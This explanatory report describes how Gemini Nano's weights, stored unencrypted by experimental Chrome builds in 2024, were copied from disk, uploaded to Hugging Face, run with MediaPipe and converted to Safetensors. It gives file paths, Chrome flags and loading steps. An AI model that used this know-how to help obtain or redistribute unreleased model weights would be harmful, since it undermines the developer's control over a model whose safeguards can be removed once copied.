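# How Gemini Nano's weights were copied out of Google Chrome in 2024

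## Gemini Nano and Chrome's built-in AI in 2024

Gemini Nano is the smallest member of Gemini, Google's family of large language models, which are programs that generate a continuation of the text they are given. Google designed Nano to run on phones and personal computers instead of in data centers, and in mid-2024 began testing it in experimental versions of Chrome. Chrome saved the model to the user's disk as an ordinary file. Within weeks people had copied that file and posted it online, although Google had not published the model.

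### Model weights

The file held the model's weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. A model like Gemini Nano has billions of them, and the developer sets their values during training by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the numbers until the output improves.

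To run the weights, a user also needs software that implements the model's architecture (the order in which the numbers are multiplied and combined) and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the short fragments, called tokens, that the model works on. A programmer could rewrite this software from scratch, but nobody can write the weights that way because they are produced by training.

Most people use AI models without having the weights. They type into a website, or write a program that sends text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, replace the model or close an account. The developer has none of these controls over someone who has the weights. That person can run the model on private hardware without sending the developer any data, and can change it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training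 it further on new examples). NTIA warns that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and notes that release is irreversible. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, can take a file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can still pass it on.

NTIA was writing about weights that developers publish on purpose, and about models with at least tens of billions of parameters, far more than Nano has. Its concerns about weapons and cyberattacks therefore do not apply here, but its account of lost control does. Part of that account applies especially to small models. Takedown requests and other legal measures can target the commercial data centers where large models tend to run, but a model that fits on a laptop does not need a data center.

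### Quantization

Nano fits on a laptop partly because Google stores its weights at low precision. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value and stores scaling factors to recover an approximation of the original.

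A model's file size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 3.25 billion weights needs 6.5 GB at 16 bits and about 1.6 GB at 4 bits, not counting the scaling factors. Real models come close to the calculated size. According to Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, needs 54 GB of graphics memory at 16 bits and 14.1 GB at 4 bits.

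Google acknowledges in *Gemma 4 QAT models*, a June 2026 post, that quantizing a model after training often makes it perform worse. It reduces the damage by simulating the low precision during training, so that the model learns weights that still work well after rounding. A 4-bit file is still an approximation, and a person who obtains only that file does not have the more precise weights the developer made it from.

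### Gemini Nano and Gemma

Google introduced Nano in December 2023 with the rest of the first Gemini generation. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) described three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for a balance of cost and quality, and Nano for use on devices. Nano came in two versions, Nano-1 with 1.8 billion parameters for devices with little memory and Nano-2 with 3.25 billion for devices with more. The team made both by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the behavior of a larger one, and quantized them to 4 bits for deployment. It also trained its smaller models on significantly more text, which improves quality for a given amount of computation at run time. The team recommended Nano for tasks such as summarization and reading comprehension.

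Nano came first to Android phones, including Google's Pixel 8. Sherwood and Lee (2024) explained in *Large Language Models On-Device with MediaPipe and TensorFlow Lite* that apps used Nano through AICore, a system service in Android 14, and that developers had to apply for early access. Android developers did not receive their own copy of the model file.

The same post, from March 2024, announced a different arrangement for other models. Google had extended MediaPipe, its public toolkit for running models on devices, to language models. Developers could convert a chosen model's weights to Google's TFLite file format and host the result with their own app or web page. At launch, the toolkit supported four openly available models: Phi 2, Falcon, Stable LM and Google's Gemma.

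Google publishes the weights of its Gemma family of models. A 4-bit version of the two-billion-parameter Gemma was already available for download when Sherwood and Lee wrote. Google was therefore already giving away small language models in 2024, and its decision to withhold Nano applied only to that product line.

Gemma and Gemini Nano have since become more closely related. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) quotes Google describing Gemma 4 as the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano, and Google offers the Gemma 4 weights on Hugging Face. But Google has still not published Nano's weights anywhere, according to a developer's 2026 post, *You can finally use the new Prompt API*.

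### The plan for Chrome

At its I/O developer conference in May 2024, Google announced that it would build Gemini Nano into desktop Chrome from version 126. *10 updates from Google I/O 2024* (Google, 2024) presented this as a way for web developers to offer AI features without worrying about capacity or cost. The "Help me write" feature, which drafts short texts such as product reviews, already used the model. John Dahlke, a director of product management for Chrome, told VentureBeat that Google had fine-tuned Nano and modified the browser to load the model quickly. The model in Chrome may therefore have differed from both versions in the 2023 report.

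Google's "built-in AI" approach put the weights on users' disks so that every website could use one model downloaded by the browser. Even the smallest generative models are about a thousand times larger than the median web page, and without a shared copy, each website that wants to run one on a visitor's computer has to send the whole model. Running the model locally also means that text can stay on the user's machine, features can work offline, and the website owner has no server bill. Patrick Brosset, who described the experiment in July 2024, considered it a drawback that developers do not get to choose the model (Brosset, 2024).

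Google planned two kinds of interface. Task APIs would each do one job, such as translation or summarization, using Nano or a specialized model. Exploratory APIs would let developers experiment. The main one, the Prompt API, would pass any instruction in ordinary language to Nano. Google also suggested an API for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize a base model for one task.

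### The early preview program

Google opened an early preview program to find out what developers wanted. It stressed on the sign-up form that these were "very early days" and said that feedback would inform its discussions with other browser makers about a common standard. In the participants' guide, *Built-in AI Early Preview Program*, Baheux, Steiner and Klepper (2024) restricted the Prompt API to local prototyping and warned that it might never launch. They expected task APIs to give significantly better results and hoped that the Prompt API would show them which ones to build.

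In practice, anyone with a suitable computer and a test version of Chrome could get the model without joining the program, which controlled who received Google's instructions and surveys. Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024), a newsletter issue of 25 June, reports that applicants needed a project idea. Its author didn't have one, but got the model running by following a method that another developer had shared on Twitter.

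Testers usually used Chrome Canary, the earliest public test version of the browser. They changed two "flags", which are switches for specific browser functions, on an internal Chrome page (Baheux and Klepper, 2024, *Participate in the Chrome built-in AI experiment*). One enabled the on-device model, and Google's guide recommended the setting that bypassed Chrome's performance requirement. The other gave web pages access to the Prompt API. After a restart, Chrome downloaded the model in the background, which could take a while. The developer Simon Willison waited an indeterminate time for a file of about 1.7 GB and eventually found it in a folder on his disk (Willison, 2024, *Chrome Prompt Playground*).

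Google asked for far more disk space than that. Baheux and colleagues listed at least 22 GB of free storage, along with 4 GB of video memory and a recent version of Windows or macOS, or Linux. In the slides for a developer talk that November, *On-device LLM with Gemini Nano*, Ryan Seddon (2024) took the 22 GB for the size of the unpacked model. According to Google's guide, the model needs much less and the rest is a safety margin.

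The Browsertech newsletter left open which of the two Nano versions Chrome used. At 4 bits per weight, Nano-1 would need about 0.9 GB and Nano-2 about 1.6 GB, so the 1.7 GB download suggests Chrome used Nano-2.

### What a web page could do

With both flags on, a web page could put Nano to work in two lines of JavaScript, the programming language of the web:

```js
const session = await window.ai.createTextSession();
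const result = await session.prompt("Write me a poem");
```

The first line opens a session with the model. The second sends it a prompt and waits for the complete reply. A variant, `promptStreaming`, returned the text as the model generated it. Before opening a session, the page could check whether the model was ready on that computer. It could also adjust the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and top-K, which limits that choice to the K most likely tokens. Google advised developers to leave both unchanged.

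The interface also had a small default context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters of English. Nano could in theory handle 32,000 tokens, but Baheux and colleagues cited a trade-off with performance. If a prompt ran over the limit, the model received only the end of it, so a page that sent "translate the following text" followed by a long article could lose the instruction. In the first weeks, sessions also had no memory, so a page holding a conversation had to resend all of it with every prompt.

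People found uses for Nano within these limits. In *Local Small Language Models in the Browser*, Liebel (2024) connected it to a tool that fills in a web form from a block of text. Connecting them took less than half an hour, and each form took about four seconds on an M1 MacBook Pro. Liebel called the results surprisingly accurate for English, although in the published example the model identified the country but missed the person's surname. *Browsertech Digest* reported success with simple JavaScript and structured lists, but also some fabrications and, more often, replies that broke off early. Google's own guide told developers to avoid tasks with right or wrong answers, since the model might be too small for them.

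The interface changed quickly. By November 2024, Seddon had listed four successive names for the call that opens a session, and code from June no longer matched the documentation. The Prompt API continued after the experiment, and the October 2026 version of Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) lists it for web pages from Chrome 148.

### The copying in outline

Web pages could only exchange text with Nano, but the weights file was on the computer of the user, who could copy it without access to Google's servers. By 25 June 2024, Browsertech Digest had already come across an unofficial dump of the weights. Around that time, a Hugging Face user called wave-on-discord posted a copy as *gemini-nano*, with a 1.78 GB weights file. Another upload, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, included instructions for running the file through MediaPipe, the toolkit that Google had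 opened to Gemma and other public models that March. A third user, QuietImpostor, converted the weights to Safetensors, a common format for sharing them, and posted the result as *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*. That version takes up 6.49 GB, almost exactly what 3.25 billion weights need at 16 bits each, which is further evidence that Chrome had been delivering Nano-2.

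## How Chrome downloaded, stored and loaded the model

Chrome downloaded Gemini Nano after installation through its component updater, which downloads and updates pieces of the browser separately from the main program. Most of the code that handled the model is public, because Google builds Chrome by adding some closed parts to an open-source browser project called Chromium. Chromium's source files carry the year they were created, but developers keep revising them, so the public code may differ in detail from the Chrome of June 2024.

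### The download

In 2024, testers triggered the download by setting a flag and restarting Chrome. Current versions download Nano once a website calls one of the built-in AI interfaces, according to *Looking Inside Chromium’s On-Device AI Stack* (2026), an engineering post by Island, which makes a browser for businesses. It is unclear whether the early versions also waited for such a call.

Chrome also rated the computer's speed. Chromium's *fix bug where on-device model isn't available when it should be* corrected an error that kept an installed model unavailable after the computer's rating changed from ineligible to eligible. The flag setting that Google recommended to testers bypassed the speed requirement.

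The component updater contacts Google's servers through an update protocol called Omaha. According to Chromium's developer guide, *Component Updater*, the updater registers all components around browser startup, waits six minutes before checking for new versions, and pauses between updates. These delays may explain some of the waiting that testers reported. Delivering components separately keeps large files out of the installer and lets Google replace a component without releasing a new browser version, but Chrome has to handle missing components.

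Every component arrives as a CRX file, which is a ZIP archive with a digital signature. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the file since. The component's identifier is the first half of a SHA-256 hash of the public key. A hash is a short value computed from data so that any change to the data changes the value. An attacker who signed a fake package with another key would therefore get a different identifier.

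Code in Chromium (2024) confirms that Chrome downloaded the model through its updater. The code monitors the updater for the model's identifier and reports the number of bytes received and the total to the part of the browser that manages AI requests.

Chrome verifies a CRX file before unpacking it. The verification code in Chromium (2017) reads the keys and signatures at the start of the file and checks that one of the keys matches the identifier. It then runs the signature check on the whole archive, reading it in blocks of up to 4,096 bytes. It can also compare a hash of the complete file with an expected value. If a single weight had changed during the download, the signature would not have matched and Chrome would have rejected the file.

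### The model folder

The general component installer in Chromium (2014) takes over after unpacking. It reads the version number from the package, deletes any existing folder for that version, and moves the unpacked files into a new folder named after the version, inside the user's Chrome data. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* gives the location on Windows, where "Chrome SxS" is Canary's folder:

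```
C:\Users\USERNAME\AppData\Local\Google\Chrome SxS\
  User Data\OptGuideOnDeviceModel\[version]\weights.bin
```

"OptGuide" stands for Optimization Guide, the Chromium service that manages the browser's machine-learning models. Island traces the name to about 2017, when the service gave the browser hints for loading pages faster. Chromium's developers added its first model around 2019 and kept the name as the service took on unrelated tasks.

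When the browser starts, the installer keeps one valid version folder and deletes the rest. An update therefore removes the previous model, so anyone who wanted to keep a particular version of Nano had to copy it elsewhere. On Macs, the installer also excludes the folder from backups because Chrome can download large components again.

### From the file to a session

Chrome runs the model in a separate process called the On-Device Model Service. The main browser process opens the model's files and passes the open files to the service. According to the service's definition in Chromium (2023), the process is separate because the text it handles may be untrusted, even though the model itself is trusted. A malicious web page could send text designed to exploit a bug in the software that runs the model. The operating system therefore confines the process to a sandbox, which Island describes as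 blocking network access and limiting access to other files. The separation also keeps the rest of the browser running if the service crashes.

The loading code in Chromium (2023) first checks the graphics processor against a list of devices that tend to crash or run very slowly. It then maps the weights into memory, so the program can use the file as if it were already there while the operating system reads parts of it from disk as needed. Changes the program makes stay in memory and do not alter the file.

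Chrome then calls ChromeML, the shared library that does the computation. A shared library is a file of compiled code that another program loads when it runs. The interface, also in Chromium (2023), has three main functions. `CreateModel` sets up the model, `ExecuteModel` runs a prompt and `DestroyModel` removes the model from memory. Chrome passes `CreateModel` the address and size of the weights, the maximum number of tokens, and the temperature and top-K settings, which default to 0.2 and 3 in this version of the code. ChromeML returns a handle, a number that identifies the loaded model, and Chrome uses it to create a session. Chrome sends each prompt to `ExecuteModel`, which returns the reply in pieces that Chrome can pass to the page as they arrive.

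The public loading code expects three separate files: a tokenizer, a description of how the weights are arranged, and the weights. The package that people copied in June 2024 had one large file and no separate tokenizer. Google had probably merged the three by then, in which case the public code predates the change.

### The files in the package

The copy that wave-on-discord uploaded on 16 June 2024 has four files and a `_metadata` folder. The repository also contains a README and a settings file, which are not part of Chrome's package.

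`weights.bin` is 1.78 GB, almost the entire package, and its name and size identify it as the model's weights. The person who posted the Canary 128 copy thought it was in Google's TFLite format. The file probably also contains a tokenizer and the description of the weights, since nothing else in the package is big enough to hold a tokenizer.

`manifest.json` is a 182-byte text file. A component's manifest must give its name and version, and the installer rejects a package without a valid version number. Chromium (2024) also defines a small record with the base model's name and version, which Chrome uses to make sure that data it later requests for new features is compatible with the model on disk. Chrome could plausibly read these two values from the manifest, but the file listing is not enough to confirm this.

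`manifest.fingerprint` is 66 bytes long. The installer reads it at startup and includes it when it registers the component with the updater. It probably identifies the exact package on the computer, so that Google's server can send only the parts that have changed (a differential update) instead of the whole model. The length fits this explanation, because a SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters in hexadecimal, which leaves two for a prefix. A fingerprint of this kind cannot be used as a decryption key.

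The `_metadata` folder appears to contain one file, since wave-on-discord uploaded five files and the other four are accounted for. Chrome extensions, which also come as CRX files, keep a file called `verified_contents.json` in a folder with the same name. Chromium (2014) describes this file as a set of signed hashes that Chrome can use to detect corrupted extension files on disk. The model's folder probably has the same kind of file, though the general component installer does not read it.

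`on_device_model_execution_config.pb` is the hardest file to interpret. The ending "pb" stands for protocol buffer, a compact Google format for structured data. The file in Nano's folder is only 253 bytes, too short for elaborate instructions, and may contain little more than default settings. Chrome stores other files with the same name in a separate part of its data, where it keeps material for individual features. Island decoded the one for summarization and found prompt templates, the instructions that Chrome combines with the user's text. Petrovic (2025), in *What does Gemini think about your brand?*, found the prompt for scam detection in another. A reader of that post opened a third and found simple quiz questions with answers, possibly a self-test for the model.

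### Integrity, secrecy and access control

Chrome's use of the signature did not make the model any harder to copy, because signing a file neither encrypts it nor restricts who can read it.

The signature shows that the download is what Google released. This mainly protects the user, because someone who controls the network cannot substitute a different model. The signature does not prevent copying, because copying leaves the file's contents unchanged. If `_metadata` does contain signed hashes, people who download the copy from Hugging Face could use them to check that it is genuine.

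Chrome probably checks the files' integrity less strictly once they are on disk. The installer runs `VerifyInstallation` after moving the files and again when it looks for installed components at startup. Each component defines its own version of this check, and Chromium (2014) says it should be quick because it can delay startup. Hashing 1.78 GB at every launch would be slow, so the model's own installer probably does something simpler, such as confirming that the expected files exist.

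Keeping the model files secret on a user's computer would require encrypting them so that they couldn't be read without a key, but none of Chrome's public code decrypts them. The updater unpacks a ZIP archive, the installer moves the files unchanged, and the loading code passes their contents directly to ChromeML. According to the interface file, ChromeML receives "raw tensor weight data" (a tensor is an array of numbers), and there is no field for a key. A component can require an encrypted connection for its download, but that only hides the data from others on the network.

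Chrome stored the weights unencrypted. The instructions with the Canary 128 upload are for running the copied file in MediaPipe, which has no access to secrets inside ChromeML and could not have read an encrypted file. The earlier evidence alone does not establish this, because the public loading code probably predates the June package and ChromeML could have decrypted the weights with a key built into the library.

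Chrome kept websites out of the model's folder but added no access controls against people using the computer. The general installer sets permissions only on ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, where it lets the owner change the folder and everyone else on the system read it. On Windows, macOS and Linux, it leaves the folder with the permissions that the user's data normally has. An older copy of the installer in Chromium shows that the permissions step was already in Chrome 106, so Google did not write it with Nano in mind.

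Stricter file permissions would not have done much to prevent copying. Chrome normally runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so the user can open any file that Chrome can. Giving Chrome access while keeping the user out would require something more, such as secure hardware, which Chrome did not use for Nano.

### The closed part of Chrome

The code inside ChromeML is the main part of this system that Google did not publish. Chromium's *Optimization Guide* lists a folder called `internals` that exists only in Google's own copies of the source code. Google did publish the interface, which a recorded Chromium change copied from the internal repository. Outsiders can see which functions ChromeML offers and what data each one needs, but not how they work. A note alongside the interface requires public code in the interface's folder to use the interface and not depend on the internal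 code directly.

Google also restricted which browsers include the library. Chromium's *[reland 2] on-device*, a change to the build settings, enabled the internal machine-learning code only for desktop versions with Google's branding. Someone who compiles Chromium from the public source gets the updater and the loading code, but not ChromeML. The server side of the update system is also private. The prompt templates for features such as summarization are not in the source code because Chrome downloads them separately.

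Google still had to put ChromeML on users' computers, so it shipped the compiled library with Chrome. The code in Chromium (2023) that loads the library looks for a file called `optimization_guide_internal` among the browser's files and looks up a function in it named `GetChromeMLAPI`, which returns the list of functions in the interface. Another Hugging Face user, dejanseo, posted a copy of the package that includes a 7.62 MB Windows library with the same file name. Compiled code is difficult to read, but programmers can run it without reading it, so one with the library, the weights and the public interface file could in principle have written a small program to run Nano without Chrome.

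People who copied the model had an easier option because the closed library was apparently similar to Google's public software. Island reverse-engineered a later version of the library and found references to MediaPipe and to LiteRT, the current name for the software around TFLite. It concluded that ChromeML probably uses similar technology to run the model. That would explain why a public toolkit could run a file Google meant only for Chrome.

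A format unique to ChromeML would have slowed down the people who copied the weights, because they would have had to study the compiled library to work out how the weights fit together, or run the library itself. But the weights would still have been on the disk, and anyone could have copied them first and worked out the format later.

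## How the file was copied, published and run outside Chrome

The people who copied Gemini Nano used pseudonyms and left only short notes on their Hugging Face pages about how they did it. The order of events has to be pieced together from a few upload dates and version numbers, and from posts by developers and journalists who were trying the model at the time.

### June and July 2024

Google probably built the testers' package on 5 June 2024. Zenn's *Chrome Dev Channel で Gemini Nano をオンデバイス LLM として試す*, a Japanese developer's notes on trying the model, gives the version number as 2024.6.5.2205, which looks like a date followed by a time.

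On 11 June, xxxinsxxx published *Chrome Gemini Nano* (2024), a browser script with notes in Chinese on how to get the model. The instructions were to install Chrome 127 or later, turn on the two flags that Google's testers used, and open an internal page that lists the browser's components. There, readers could request the download by hand from an entry named "Optimization Guide On Device Model". If the entry was missing, xxxinsxxx suggested checking that the browser's language was US English, trying another flag setting, or waiting ten minutes or more. Chrome keeps the downloaded files in a folder called `OptGuideOnDeviceModel`, so the entry's name was also a good clue to finding them.

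The user wave-on-discord uploaded a copy five days later, on 16 June. If it came from the 5 June package, the weights were on Hugging Face eleven days after Google built them.

Wider attention came about a week later, on 24 June, when a demo spread on Twitter in which Nano answered while the user was still typing, often in under a tenth of a second. Browsertech Digest covered the demo the next day, found the model two to four times slower on an M3 MacBook Pro, and mentioned the unofficial dump. It also said Google would probably release the weights itself if the new interfaces reached the stable version of Chrome. The Prompt API has since reached stable Chrome without Google releasing the weights.

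AI News, a newsletter that uses language models to summarize discussions on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, also reported the copying. Its issue *Shall I compare thee to a Sonnet's day?* (2024), which covers 24 and 25 June, mentions the latest Canary running Gemini locally. Another issue, from about the same days, leads with Nano and reports that someone had extracted both "base" and "instruct-tuned" weights and posted them to Hugging Face. A base model only continues text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. There may have been only one set of weights. PromptLayer, a site that catalogs models, describes the wave-on-discord upload as a single base model with some instruction tuning, and an automated summary could easily have turned that into two models.

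On 26 June, Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024) brought the news to ordinary phone and gadget enthusiasts, explaining the flags and the manual download. On 3 July, Willison published the location of the model folder on a Mac. His post does not mention the copies on Hugging Face, but his figure of about 1.7 GB is consistent with their size of 1.78 billion bytes, which is 1.66 GB if a gigabyte is counted in powers of two, as some software does.

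### The copies on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted at least two copies of the original file by about the end of June. The user oongaboongahacker uploaded the second, *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin*. Its upload date is uncertain because Hugging Face shows the age of older uploads only in months. The site listed the file as five months old in mid-November 2024 and nine months old in late March 2025, so it was probably uploaded in June 2024.

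It is not known who copied the model first. The wave-on-discord upload is the earliest with a known date, but oongaboongahacker may have posted the file a few days earlier, and someone else may have shared the weights privately before either of them.

wave-on-discord posted Chrome's whole package, while oongaboongahacker posted only `weights.bin` and a model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face. oongaboongahacker's upload therefore lacks the manifest, which contains the package's version number and would help identify the release of Nano.

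The Chrome version does not reliably identify the release of Nano that was copied. A third user, eadx, posted a copy, probably later, with the card *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. Chrome's component updater delivers the model separately from the browser, so two people with the same version of Canary could have had different releases of Nano. The number may not even be the version that eadx used. The card is about as long as the 4.92 kB one in oongaboongahacker's repository, which a user called adarshxs had revised, and eadx may have copied the text along with the file.

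A hash comparison could show whether the copies are identical. Hugging Face gives this SHA-256 hash for the file from oongaboongahacker:

```
bad5926061c8942fbed91b42266c76ac
4d5b7e79d352a205466bf29950af0191
```

The file list for wave-on-discord's copy gives only a size, 1.78 GB, which matches oongaboongahacker's copy to the nearest ten million bytes. The two are probably the same file, since both date from June and Chrome was distributing the 5 June package around then, but nobody has shown that they are. The matching size is weak evidence, because two releases of one model with the same number of weights at the same precision would take up nearly the same space even if Google had retrained the model in between.

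None of the uploaders presented the model as their own work. Under "License" on the eadx copy's card, the uploader wrote "I dont own shit", explained that they had only extracted the weights, and linked to Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. The uploader offered no license and, not owning the weights, could not have granted one. Google's terms, covered in a later section, determine what users were allowed to do with the file.

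Interest in the copies was modest. The wave-on-discord repository had 102 likes by early November 2024, and oongaboongahacker's had 16. Likes don't reliably show how many people downloaded the file, and Hugging Face does not track downloads for the eadx copy.

### Running the file in MediaPipe

The card on the eadx copy contains instructions for running Nano with Google's sample code for MediaPipe. The sample is a web page with a box for the prompt, a button and a space for the reply. The user puts the page and the weights in one folder, enters the name of the weights file in the code, and starts a local web server, a small program that sends files to the browser on the same computer. The page then loads the model and enables the button. PromptLayer also describes MediaPipe as the way to load the wave-on-discord copy.

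The last step in the instructions is to open the page in Chrome, so "outside Chrome" here means outside Chrome's built-in AI system. The copied model could run in a Chrome tab without using the Prompt API, ChromeML or the browser's model folder. The page downloads MediaPipe's code from a public server and runs the model on the user's machine.

The file in Chrome was already in a format that MediaPipe could read, so no one had to convert it first. *Unlocking 7B+ language models in your browser* (Mullen, 2024), a post by one of MediaPipe's engineers, lists two requirements that shaped the toolkit. A single library had to work with many models, and it had to accept the single-file TFLite format that Google uses across many of its products.

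The file also looked like those Google was already giving developers. According to Google's *LLM Inference guide for Web*, MediaPipe's conversion script produces `.bin` files for Android, iOS and the web. The code example Sherwood and Lee published in March 2024 loads a file called `model.bin`. Google's guide to storing models in the browser uses a 4-bit version of Gemma, which is also a single `.bin` file, 1.35 GB in size.

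To run Nano, MediaPipe had to read its file format and also carry out the right calculations in the right order. In March 2024, MediaPipe officially supported only four model architectures, including Gemma's. Sherwood and Lee wrote that any weights compatible with one of those architectures would work. Nano may have been similar enough to Gemma to be compatible. MediaPipe may also have contained unadvertised support for Nano.

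Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* later described LiteRT-LM as the engine behind both Gemini Nano in Chrome and open models in MediaPipe's language-model interface. This supports Island's conclusion, reached by taking ChromeML apart, that the closed library resembles Google's public tools. However, the post describes a later state of the software, so it does not show how much code ChromeML and MediaPipe shared in June 2024.

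### How a browser loads a model this large

Web pages normally handle files of a few megabytes, and a browser limits how much memory each part of a page can use. Mullen explains how MediaPipe works within those limits.

Most of MediaPipe is written in C++, a language that browsers cannot run directly. Google compiles it to WebAssembly, a low-level code that all major browsers run quickly inside a sandbox. The heavy arithmetic takes place on the graphics processor, which MediaPipe reaches through a browser interface called WebGPU. Before the model can answer anything, its weights have to travel from the disk to the graphics processor, and they pass through four kinds of memory on the way:

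1. the browser's file-reading interface brings in the raw data;
2. JavaScript receives it;
3. JavaScript passes it to the WebAssembly code;
4. the WebAssembly code uploads it to the graphics processor's memory.

Many of JavaScript's basic data containers cannot hold more than about 2 GB. WebAssembly used 32-bit memory addresses, so it could address at most 2³² bytes, or about 4.3 GB. The last stage depends on the user's hardware, and Mullen thought most modern laptops had enough graphics memory.

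Nano's file is 1.78 GB, which is under both fixed limits and even below the 2 GB that had troubled Google's engineers, who had written their own copying routines for the March launch to handle larger files. A model with three billion weights takes about 3 GB at 8 bits per weight, the precision Sherwood and Lee used for most of their speed tests. Nano-2 has slightly more weights than that but stores each in 4 bits, so its file was easier to load than those of some models MediaPipe officially supported.

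In August 2024, two months after the first uploads, Google released a new loader for much bigger models. Google tested it on a version of Gemma with seven billion parameters, stored in an 8.6 GB file. Like other language models, Gemma consists mostly of a stack of similar layers, each of which uses the output of the one before. This version has 28. The new loader fetches one small block of weights at a time and sends it to the graphics processor before fetching the next. Mullen reports that this cut the peak WebAssembly memory needed to load the stack by more than 99%.

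The new loader reads the file only once and cannot go back to a block it has passed. If the blocks are not in the order the program needs, the loader stores the early ones temporarily until it needs them. At worst, it would have to store the whole file, which for a model of this size still fits within the roughly 16 GB that Chrome allows a tab. Nano did not need any of this. But the code in the eadx card requests MediaPipe without specifying a version, so anyone who follows the instructions gets the current release instead of the one from June 2024, and the instructions could stop working even if the weights stay the same.

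### Doubts about the file

In the Hugging Face thread *how to quantize to GGUF quantization*, people discussed how to convert the model for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. One user objected that the model could not be real and, citing a staff member, wrote that Hugging Face's staff would delete the real Gemini Nano in under 30 minutes. Another user had already downloaded the file and removed it.

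The fact that the copies stayed up on Hugging Face is no reason to think they were fake. That argument depends on the company acting quickly, and there is little sign that it did. The wave-on-discord copy was still up in November 2024 and oongaboongahacker's in March 2025, though a file can stay online for months because its owner has not complained. Xenova, a Hugging Face employee, has a repository named "gemini-nano" with a tokenizer and settings files but no weights, though an employee's own upload does not amount to company policy.

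Running the file in MediaPipe answers part of the objection. If the replies make sense, the file must be complete and contain a working language model, since a hoax file of random numbers would fail immediately.

Running the file successfully does not prove which model it contains. Someone could have renamed a public model that MediaPipe supports, or fine-tuned Nano before posting it, and the replies would still be fluent. Asking the model its name would not help much, because language models often give the wrong name, and another Google model might also answer "Gemini".

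The other evidence makes a hoax very unlikely. Google's public 4-bit Gemma is 1.35 GB, so the 1.78 GB file was not that model under a new name. Willison found a file of about the same size in a folder that Chrome had filled. wave-on-discord also posted the small files that come with a Chrome component, which a forger would have had little reason to invent.

In June 2024, anyone with a suitable computer could have let Chrome download the model and compared its hash with that of the uploaded file. A match would have proved that the uploaded file was the one Google was distributing. This check has since become harder because Chrome deletes the old model when it installs a new one, and genuine files from different releases would have different hashes.

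### Whether this was "extraction"

The uploaders, AI News and Browsertech Digest all used the word "extracted", which makes the copying sound harder than it was. Chrome downloaded the weights separately from the browser's compiled program, so Browsertech Digest was wrong to say they came from the "Chrome binary".

The user already had permission to open the file containing Nano's weights, and the copy was exact. Copying it required neither of two methods used to obtain other models. The first, which AI security research usually calls model extraction, is to send a model many queries and use the answers to reconstruct it. This can take a lot of computing power and gives only an approximation. The second is to recover a model from an app that encrypts it, by finding the key or by reading the weights from memory after the app has decrypted them.

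"Copying" is the more accurate word, and the part that took some knowledge was recognizing what the file was. The card on the eadx copy says the file "seems to be" in TFLite format and includes a diagram of the model's architecture. A developer who had tried Google's Gemma demo that spring could have made the same guess from the file's name and size, and tested it by changing one line of Google's sample code.

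## Converting the weights to Safetensors

The copied file worked in MediaPipe, but most people who experiment with language models use other programs, such as llama.cpp or Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models. Neither could read Nano's file. The Hugging Face user QuietImpostor published three converted versions between the summer of 2024 and January 2025, but there is no public record of anyone generating a sentence with them.

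### What a conversion involves

A Safetensors file contains arrays of numbers, each with a name and a shape, and no code. Chrome's file stores its arrays in Google's TFLite format. A converter has to find each array, turn its compressed integers back into ordinary decimal numbers, give it the name the new software expects, and write it to the new file. The user also needs a description of the architecture and a tokenizer, which usually come as small, separate files.

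The arrays were probably easy to find, because a TFLite file records the name, shape and position of each one. dejanseo's *gemini_nano_v1*, another copy of the 1.78 GB model, includes the images `weights.png` and `weights.svg`. They are probably diagrams of the file's contents, like the one on the eadx card.

Renaming the arrays doesn't change their numbers, but whoever does it has to know what each array is for. For example, Transformers looks for one of the matrices in a Gemma model's first layer under the name `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight`, and can't use the matrix if it has a different name. Programs also differ in whether a matrix's rows stand for its inputs or its outputs. A mistake here usually causes an immediate error if the matrix isn't square. A square matrix has the same shape either way, and a wrong guess gives "fluent nonsense rather than an error", according to *Razor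 weights*, the notes to a set of converted models.

The tokenizer has to match the model too. It turns text into token numbers, and each number selects one row of the embedding table, an array with a row for every token in the vocabulary. With another model's tokenizer, a word would select a row learned for a different token.

Google's *Hugging Face Safetensors를 MediaPipe 작업으로 변환*, the Korean edition of a developer guide, explains how to export a Gemma model from Safetensors to TFLite and bundle the result with its tokenizer. Anyone converting Chrome's file to Safetensors had to reverse those steps for Gemini Nano, which the guide does not cover.

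### Undoing the quantization

The usual formula for turning a stored integer back into a weight is:

```
weight ≈ scale × (stored integer − zero point)
```

The scale is the distance between neighboring permitted values. The zero point is the integer that represents a weight of zero, and many formats fix it at 0 instead of storing it. A group of weights shares one scale because a separate scale for every weight would take up more space than quantization saves.

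The exact quantization scheme in Nano's June 2024 file is unknown, but a later browser version of one of Google's open models provides an example. *Gemma 4 E2B-it WebGPU W4* describes quantizing one of the model's large tables to integers from −7 to 7, with one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights and no zero point.

If the largest weight in such a group, ignoring signs, is 1.40, mapping it to 7 gives a scale of 1.40 ÷ 7 = 0.2. The developer's software divides each weight by 0.2 and rounds to the nearest integer. The converter later multiplies these integers by 0.2 to approximate the original weights.

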